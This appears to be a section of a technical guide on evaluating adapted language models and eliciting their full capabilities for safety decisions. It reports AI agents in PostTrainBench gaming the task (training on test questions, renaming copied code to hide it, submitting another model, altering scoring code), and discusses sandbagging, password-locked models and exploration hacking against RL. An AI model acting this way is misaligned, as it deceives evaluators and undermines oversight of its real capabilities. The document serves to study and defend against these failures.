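On an easy test, adaptation can raise every score to nearly 100%, where even large differences in skill amount to only a few points. Suppose model A scores 80% and model B scores 90%, and adaptation then removes three-quarters of each model's errors. They now score 95% and 97.5%. B still makes half as many errors as A, but its lead has fallen from 10 points to 2.5.

B's lead is also harder to distinguish from chance after adaptation. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference falls only from about 3.2 points to 1.7, and B's lead drops from more than three standard errors to about one and a half. Someone could easily conclude that B's original lead came mostly from familiarity, when the lead shrank because the test had become too easy.

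NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, advises evaluators of leading models to check whether a benchmark is saturated, meaning it no longer usefully separates high-scoring models. Evaluators who adapt models should check the adapted scores for saturation, because training can raise scores from well below the benchmark's maximum to close to it.

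Reporting the share of errors removed can help readers compare gains from different starting scores. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, trained an Nvidia model by RL on coding tasks. Its score rose from 86.9% to 92.1% on SWE-bench Pro V2 and from 27.9% to 32.6% on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark. The gains are similar in percentage points (5.2 and 4.7), but the first removed about 40% of the model's failures and the second about 7%.

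This measure also becomes unreliable very close to 100%, because many of the remaining failures may come from faulty questions that no model could get right. A harder test in the same format is better, if one exists.

### Loss of other skills

Training on one task can make a model worse at others. On *UrBLiMP* (2025), a test of Urdu grammar, the pretrained Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters did significantly better than their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning is much broader than the training an evaluator would do before a test, but the result shows that further training can weaken existing skills.

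If the evaluator fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model for every benchmark, any ability lost in one copy doesn't affect the other results. The risk is greater when one adapted copy takes several tests, or when a benchmark needs several skills and the practice data cover only some of them. In both cases the score may be too low. The simplest check is to run the original and adapted models on a few unrelated benchmarks. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* does this with ten, including tests of reasoning, common sense and knowledge.

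A lower score on one of these benchmarks still might not mean that the model has lost a skill. After Mehta and Chen trained Nemotron to follow complex instructions, its success rate on one requirement in the benchmark IFBench, to indent each line further than the one before, fell from 56.9% to 33.3%. This seems to be mainly because the model put the lines inside a code block more often. The markers at the start and end of the block weren't indented, so the checking program rejected the answer. Reading the new failures takes little time and can keep evaluators from mistaking a formatting habit for a lost skill.

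Some side effects are more serious. After another copy of Nemotron was trained on questions about documents, its pass rate on AutomationBench, a test of office work with software tools, rose by 8.0 percentage points. But the share of tasks in which it broke at least one rule also rose, from 34.7% to 40.0%, which a company that looked only at the pass rate would have missed.

### Adaptation to one piece of test software

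A model that practises in one agent harness may learn both the task and how that harness works. It will then score higher in that harness than in others, and a comparison run there will favour it over models that trained elsewhere.

Mehta and Chen's study is useful here because they tested some of their trained models under more than one set of conditions. They trained a separate add-on to Nemotron's weights on each of five datasets, then compared each result with the original model under the same conditions. These are some of the gains, with 95% confidence intervals:

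| Trained on | Tested on | Conditions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | OpenCode, a harness used in training | 6.3 (2.4 to 10.6) |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminus 2, a harness not used in training | 1.6 (−2.2 to 5.4) |
| Coding | New coding tasks | Same reasoning effort as in training | 8.6 (6.4 to 10.8) |
| Coding | New coding tasks | Full reasoning effort | 2.4 (−0.2 to 5.1) |
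| Tool use | AutomationBench | The benchmark's own software, not used in training | 12.7 (9.3 to 16.2) |
| Tool use | HANDBOOK.md | OpenHands, a harness not used in training | 12.8 (9.5 to 16.2) |
| Charts | Chartography | With the tools used in training | 11.2 (7.5 to 15.0) |
| Charts | Chartography | No tools | 0.2 (−2.6 to 2.8) |

Tool-use training clearly helped outside the software the model had practised in. For coding, the gain on Terminal-Bench was much smaller in the unfamiliar harness and could be zero. But the two intervals overlap a good deal, so the study doesn't firmly establish that the harness made a difference. The contrast between levels of reasoning effort is clearer and suggests that a model can adapt to a test setting as well as to a program.

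Training taught the model to measure marks on a chart by writing code, which helps anyone who gives it the same tools. It barely improved the model's ability to read charts without them, so a claim that the model "understands charts better" would be too broad.

Mehta and Chen work at Surge AI, which built the training data, HANDBOOK.md and Chartography. The AutomationBench result is therefore the best evidence that the gains carry over, since other people built that benchmark and it uses its own software. Other evaluators can check whether gains carry over by running both the original and the adapted model in a second harness. Testing only the adapted model isn't enough, because the second harness may raise or lower every model's score.

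### Picking the best of many versions

Reporting the best test score among several adapted versions of a model inflates the result, just as it does with prompts. It can even make a harmful adaptation look helpful. Suppose four versions would each score 60% on an unlimited supply of questions. On the actual test, luck gives each an equal and independent chance of scoring 58% or 62%. The best of the four will score 62% unless all four are unlucky, which happens 1 time in 16. The average reported score is therefore

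$$\frac{15}{16} \times 62 + \frac{1}{16} \times 58 = 61.75,$$

though every version is worth only 60%. Now suppose the original model is worth 61% and scores 61%. Adaptation made it slightly worse, but the evaluator will conclude 15 times out of 16 that it helped.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, using 11 open-weight models and the mathematics and law questions in MMLU-Pro. They searched for better prompts with two automated methods, then compared several ways of reporting the result. On average, the best candidate's score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference score, depending on the subject and search method. In 23 of the 44 mathematics cases with random search, the best candidate's score also led to the wrong conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt.

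These figures overstate the role of luck, because the reference is a weighted average over all the shortlisted candidates rather than the true score of the best one. The weights are nearly equal, so a prompt with 40% accuracy counts only about 1.1 times as much as one with 30%. Some of the difference is therefore the real advantage of a better prompt, as the researchers acknowledge.

Another of their comparisons better isolates the effect of luck. They repeatedly chose the best prompt using one part of the questions and scored it on the rest. The scores were about 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than when they chose and scored on the same questions, a small difference that could still reverse a close comparison.

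The same bias affects the choice of learning rates, checkpoints and training datasets, and choosing them on separate questions also corrects it. When questions are scarce, repeating the selection and scoring with different random splits and averaging the results makes the final score depend less on any one split.

### When AI agents do the adapting

AI agents can now carry out the whole adaptation, which makes it much easier to put serious effort into adapting every model. But an agent that has to maximise a score may break the rules to do so. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small base model, a benchmark, internet access and 10 hours on one H100 chip. The agents could train the model however they liked, but they weren't allowed to use test data, change the scoring code or start from a different model. The study covered four base models and seven benchmarks.

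A language model checked the agents' code and data and flagged contamination 23 times across five agents. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions from a GPQA test set and repeated them ten times in its training data. Claude Opus 4.6 received 12 of the flags in 84 runs. In some runs it put test questions into its training scripts, and once it renamed the functions in copied programming problems, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 failed to train one of the models and submitted the developer's instruction-tuned version instead. In earlier trials with simpler instructions, an agent running in OpenAI's Codex altered the scoring code to raise its result.

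Some violations were less blatant. The function-calling benchmark BFCL has a file labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on it, perhaps by mistake. Opus 4.6 sometimes checked which BFCL questions the model it was training had failed, then wrote new training examples to target those failures. Training on such examples can make the score a poor guide to performance on new questions, even if none of them is a test question.

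Rank and colleagues gave every flagged run the base model's original score. This penalty makes sense in a competition between agents, but not when the aim is to measure the base model, because legitimate adaptation may achieve a far higher score. An evaluator measuring the base model should instead discard the run and repeat it. The checking model can also miss violations or flag runs that broke no rules, so someone should read the evidence behind important results.

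The agents' scores also need a proper baseline. The best agent raised the weighted average over the seven benchmarks from 7.5% to 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own instruction-tuned models. But the base models scored 18.1% without further training when Rank and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt and removed the chat template. Better prompting alone therefore gave about two-thirds of the best agent's improvement. Rank and colleagues expect an agent could reach about 30% mainly by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers.

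Agents have improved since then. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) lists Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol at 36.5% on Qwen3-4B, one of the four base models, against 44.8% for the official instruction-tuned version. Results can also vary greatly between runs. In the original study, GPT-5.2's score on BFCL averaged 52.5% with a standard deviation of 40.8 points, so if an evaluator ran an agent only once per model, the differences between models' scores might mostly be due to chance variation in the agent's runs.

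Instructions alone didn't prevent cheating, even though the agents often restated the rules correctly. It is safer to keep the final test questions and scoring code on a machine the agent can't reach. The evaluator can also compare the submitted weights with those of the original model and any released instruction-tuned version, since a copied model would match the released version. If the benchmark is public, the final test needs new questions, because an agent can find the existing ones online.

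### What to report

Under the AI Security Institute's protocol for elicitation experiments, researchers should set a suitable baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They should also look for glaring failures, keep test data out of training and allow for differences between training and test data. The institute's researchers report negative results as well as positive ones, partly to avoid repeating each other's work. This also lets readers see how many attempts came before the successful one.

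Under the rule in NAAIMES, the evaluator uses 2 to 5 questions for exploring by hand, 70% to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. These shares are a rough starting point and can leave too few questions for a close comparison. With a 500-question benchmark, the final set would have only 100 to 150 questions, and a score of 60% would have a standard error of 4 to 5 points. An evaluator who needs to separate similar models should tune on fewer questions and keep more for the final score.

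Besides the configuration details in the *Frontier Lag* checklist, a report on adapted models should include:

- each model's score before and after adaptation, with its best prompt as a further baseline
- the source and amount of training data, with a separate score for each source tried
- every setting tried on each model, including those that failed, and how the evaluator chose the final one
- which questions the evaluator used for training, tuning and final scoring, including any used without their answers
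- the number of runs and adapted versions, with the spread of their scores and a confidence interval for the final result
- results on a few unrelated benchmarks and, for agents, in a second harness
- if an AI agent did the adapting, what it could access, how the evaluator checked its work and what happened to runs that broke the rules

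## Estimating the most a model could do, for safety decisions

When a developer tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network, how the model ranks against others matters less than whether its ability falls short of a dangerous level. Overstating that ability may lead the developer to delay or restrict a harmless model, while understating it may lead to the release of a dangerous model with too few safeguards. Once the weights are public, the release can't be reversed.

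The evaluator should therefore try to get the best performance that a plausible user could get, rather than prepare every model equally. That performance depends on the user, since a well-funded team of engineers could get very different results from a model than a novice with a chat window could. The AI Security Institute compares malicious actors by their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their computing resources.

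METR (2024) recommends estimating what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, even when the developer keeps the weights private. Someone might steal the weights, an employee might modify the model, and many users will try prompts and tools that the evaluator never thought of. Active elicitation also makes it harder for a developer to pass the test by adjusting the model to fail its specific tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability.

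Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* suggests judging whether evaluators have tried hard enough by comparing them with the people who might misuse the model. If 100 skilled full-time contractors can't get dangerous help from a model, a few lone terrorists probably can't either. This reasoning fails for open-weight models, because the whole research community can keep improving them for years, and no team of testers can match that effort.

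### Models with a known hidden skill

Normally nobody knows how much ability a test has missed. To create cases with a known answer, researchers train "password-locked" models, which show a skill only when the prompt contains a password and otherwise perform like a much weaker model. They then try to bring out the skill without the password. The score with the password shows how much there was to find, so they can calculate

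$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{S_{\text{elicited}} - S_{\text{locked}}}{S_{\text{password}} - S_{\text{locked}}}.$$

If a model scores 20% without the password, 80% with it and 74% after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning has recovered 90% of the hidden performance.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, using models of about 7 billion parameters that are now old. The main tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code and answering MMLU questions. On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest that a long answer gives the model more information and is harder to memorise. An MMLU answer is one of four letters, so it carries at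 most 2 bits, and a model can easily memorise a handful of these letters without changing how it answers other questions.

Demonstrations from one area of mathematics restored performance in the other areas the lock covered, though on MMLU the effect varied by subject. Demonstrations from an area the lock didn't cover were much less effective.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for correct answers instead of supplying them. This recovered most of the hidden skill at writing code and explaining errors. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a poor solver that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

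*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) added another method, activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out the hidden skill on multiple-choice questions, but steering failed. On code, only fine-tuning worked.

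Le and colleagues then got steering to work by changing how it was done. Ordinary steering adds a fixed amount to the activations in some direction. They instead moved the activations to the position they have in that direction when the model answers honestly. If $h$ is an activation, $v$ is the direction (a vector of length 1) and $t$ is the honest position, the new activation is

$$h' = h - (h^\top v)v + tv.$$

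The subtraction removes the activation's old position in that direction, and the last term adds the honest position. In one small model, accuracy stayed at the locked level until the activation had moved about 61% of the way to the honest position, then rose sharply. A smaller shift would have had almost no effect, which may be why earlier attempts failed.

On multiple-choice questions, this method recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance in eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, compared with 90% to 103% for fine-tuning. (A figure above 100% means the model did slightly better than with the password.) On code, the new method recovered 92% to 105% in three models specialised for programming, but only 39% in a general-purpose one. On locked models released by Hofstätter and colleagues, it recovered 99% and 94% for two Mistral models and 44% for a Gemma model.

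The method needs a few examples of the model answering honestly, which Le and colleagues got by using the password. Without it, they recovered only about 28%. An evaluator who suspects a real model of hiding a skill has no password, so fine-tuning is still the more practical method.

Fine-tuning can also do badly. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, compared it with five worked examples in the prompt. These are some of their accuracies, in percent, with the spread over five fine-tuning runs:

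| Model | Why it underperformed | Five examples in the prompt | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | Password lock | 57.8 | 28.2 ± 17.1 |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | Password lock | 51.4 | 17.8 ± 4.2 |
| Mistral-24B | Instructions in the prompt | 15.6 | 68.1 ± 9.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Instructions in the prompt | 73.0 | 63.6 ± 19.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Instructions in the prompt | 51.3 | 62.4 ± 7.4 |

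The most likely explanation for the first two rows is too little suitable training data. The researchers mention training sets of 4 and 16 demonstrations, far fewer than the few hundred that Greenblatt and colleagues needed on multiple choice. They also drew their demonstrations from MMLU, but these locked models hide answers to questions about hazardous knowledge. Whatever the cause, neither method was always better, so an evaluator should try both and keep the higher score. The spread in Qwen3-32B's results is also a reason to repeat the fine-tuning several times, since one unlucky run could make a capable model look safe.

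Some password locks are harder to undo, including one that Le and colleagues designed to resist elicitation. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the hidden performance and steering recovered none, although the model still performed well with the password. Niyigaba and colleagues had more success fine-tuning two models of this kind, reaching 58% and 29% accuracy. Fine-tuning that works on an ordinary password lock may therefore fail on a model that hides a skill in another way.

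### When a fine-tuned score is a trustworthy limit

A model's score after fine-tuning shows that it can do at least that well. To treat the score as an upper limit, the evaluator must also argue that no important capability remains hidden. According to Redwood Research's essay, this argument requires three conditions. A model that holds back on the test must also hold back on the training tasks, holding back must worsen its training loss or reward, and the training must be effective enough to remove the behaviour.

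If a model holds back only on tasks missing from the training set, training may never affect that behaviour. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a locked model that sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, only on a set of hacking challenges. Training it on other tasks hardly changed its score on the challenges, while a single demonstration from the set raised that score by about 35 percentage points. Another model underperformed on many tasks, and training on almost any one of them improved the rest. The training tasks should therefore closely match the test, even though a looser match is sometimes enough when a model underperforms on many tasks.

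Weak demonstrations cause a different problem, because a model can match them perfectly and still perform below its full ability. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from the weaker Llama 7B as demonstrations, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their scores with the password, however many demonstrations they received. Human experts would also be weak demonstrators for a model that outperforms them.

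Human demonstrations can be unsuitable even for a model that is no better than people. Redwood Research notes that on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as people did. An agent trained to copy people and run it less often might do worse than it would with its own approach. RL lets the model find an approach that suits it, provided the evaluator can recognise a good result.

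Redwood Research expects a few examples to be enough to stop a model from holding back, because this is a simple change. The results with single demonstrations support this for long answers, but the MMLU results show that the number of examples needed depends on how much each one conveys. Redwood's essay also suggests that the reason a model underperforms shouldn't matter much to whether training can fix it. That looks too optimistic now that fine-tuning has largely failed to remove some locks. Even among Greenblatt and colleagues' toy models, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked later.

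Another weakness of RL is that it can only reward successes that occur. Suppose an evaluator samples 32 answers to each of 1,000 questions, or 32,000 in all. If each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, the chance of at least one success is about 96%. If each has a 1 in a million chance, that falls to about 3%, and the model will almost certainly have nothing to learn from. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed that models trained to avoid successful answers could resist RL in this way, though fine-tuning on example solutions quickly restored their skills.

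If a model's score doesn't improve during RL, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks the skill. The evaluator can suggest strategies to the model, or fine-tune it on some imperfect solutions before starting RL. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning followed by RL often reached high accuracy in fewer steps than RL alone.

Tests on password-locked models can't show how well elicitation would work on every hidden skill. Researchers can lock only skills that they already know how to elicit, because they need the model's score with the password for comparison. Taylor and colleagues also warn that eliciting skills from real models may be harder, especially if the models can adapt to the attempt.

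### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialised data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

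The original model refused to answer one set of questions about biological threats and scored zero. After further training, it beat the human experts' baseline of about 20%. The gain came partly from removing the refusals and partly from improved ability, so the zero was almost useless as a measure of what the model could do.

For biology, OpenAI trained the model with a web browser and specialised questions. The trained model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of the company's biology tests and lower on the others. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats.

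Hacking improved much less. After training on 264 practice challenges, the model did slightly better on professional-level ones, but the difference was within the margin of error. It had never refused these tasks, even before this training, and the researchers attribute most of its failures to general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands. Fine-tuning on successful solutions or choosing among several possible actions added no more than 4 points.

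OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either area. OpenAI went much further than direct evaluation, using some of its best training methods. Still, Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their training set was fairly small and included no real undiscovered software flaws. Their agent software was simple, and an attacker might add back some of the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining.

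OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open models to see how much its release would add to what attackers already had. It fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other models. This would be a serious flaw in a leaderboard, but here it errs on the side of caution because it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the released version of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues point out a weakness in this kind of comparison: if every developer releases a model only slightly more capable than the last, capabilities can reach a dangerous level even though each step looks small.

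### Deciding which failures count

METR's guidelines give evaluators a way to estimate what more elicitation would achieve without doing all of it. The evaluator begins with basic fine-tuning, good tools and a set of practice tasks, then sorts the remaining failures by how easy they would be to fix:

| Kind of failure | Example | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses, or a bug cuts off the instructions | Fixes it and reruns the task, or counts the run as a success |
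| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Tries to improve the model on practice tasks, but lets failures in the final test stand |
| Trade-off | The model checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Either corrects it in the final test or tries to fix it on practice tasks beforehand |

Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, fails 40 and refuses 20. Its raw score is 40%. If it would have solved half of the tasks it refused, as it did with the tasks it attempted, its score without refusals would be 50%. Counting every refusal as a success gives 60%. This estimate is probably too high, but it may be acceptable if 60% is still well below the dangerous level. If it isn't, the evaluator should stop the model from refusing and run those tasks again.

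METR also recommends checking the whole procedure on a model with known abilities, and perhaps on a password-locked one. The evaluators finish by declaring that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin is large enough. Another team can later test the declaration by trying to get better performance from the model. METR describes these rules as informed guesses that it hadn't yet tested in a full evaluation. Classifying failures also takes judgment, and a developer who wants a low score could call a fixable failure "real", so METR wants outsiders to be able to review the transcripts and the reason given for each failure.

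Official rules can also use declarations like these. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers risk assessment for models that pose systemic risks, according to the Future of Life Institute. A regulator reading such an assessment needs to know how hard the developer tried to raise the model's score, as well as the score itself. The AI Security Institute's 2026 work on token budgets, described earlier, is a good example because it reports results at several stated budgets.

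### How large a margin to leave

A developer can allow for what its tests missed by acting before the measured score reaches the dangerous level. If that level is $T$ and the safety margin is $m$, it adds safeguards once

$$S \geq T - m.$$

If the dangerous level is 50% and the margin is 15 points, a developer would act at 35%. The forum post *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* gives three reasons for such a margin: the developer may not have elicited the model's full capability, may want months of warning, and may need to allow for later advances in elicitation.

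There is little evidence on how large the margin should be. METR describes its study of GPT-4 agents, discussed earlier, as research that could inform the margin. In that study, better agent software added 8 points, while OpenAI's further training of the base model had added 25. A 10-point margin would have covered only the first improvement. The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, but a developer can't work out from this how many points to add on a particular test.

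A safety margin also has to reflect how people will use the model. In the AI Security Institute's tests, a larger token budget let the best models handle hacking tasks about seven times as long. If a developer had tested with the smaller budget and doubled the result as a margin, its estimate would still have been far too low.

Adding points to a measured score doesn't work well when every score is zero. In OpenAI's simulated company networks, neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss succeeded without hints. A model that completes nine of ten necessary steps and one that completes none both score 0%, though the first is much closer to being dangerous. Giving hints, as OpenAI did, or scoring each step separately helps distinguish them.

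The test tasks may also differ from what a model would have to do to pose the threat. METR's *autonomy evals guide* says its tasks aren't closely tied to particular threats and mostly measure general engineering and research ability. A safety margin based only on elicitation doesn't cover that difference.

The margin can be smaller if the developer keeps the weights secure, because it can repeat the tests as methods improve and add safeguards when necessary. A developer that releases the weights must allow in advance for every later improvement an attacker could use.

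### Skills that the evaluator supplied

Strong elicitation can also lead evaluators to credit a model with abilities they supplied themselves. Greenblatt and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model can translate French words. Asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary supplies the skill being tested.

Taylor and colleagues found the same problem in training. The demonstration raised a locked model's score on hacking challenges by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13, so much of the gain from the demonstration probably wasn't hidden skill. Models with no lock improved too, one by 10 points on the science benchmark GPQA. In tic-tac-toe, one demonstration took most models to nearly 100%, because the computer opponent always replied the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves it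 had seen.

Whether such gains should count depends on the threat. If attackers can fine-tune the model themselves, the harm is much the same whether the training revealed a skill or taught it. The evaluator should count gains the attackers could plausibly achieve, but not those that depend on data or expertise they lack. Wallace and colleagues note that some of their biology datasets took more expertise to build than a novice would have, so their result probably overstates what a novice could do with gpt-oss.

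If users can only send prompts to the model, they may never have access to a skill that appears after extensive fine-tuning. The evaluator can then report the score with the best prompts and tools separately from the score after fine-tuning, and use the fine-tuned score to judge what would happen if someone stole the weights. For an open release, giving an older public model the same training also helps. If the older model reaches the same score, attackers could already get that ability elsewhere, and the new release adds little danger from the ability the test measures.
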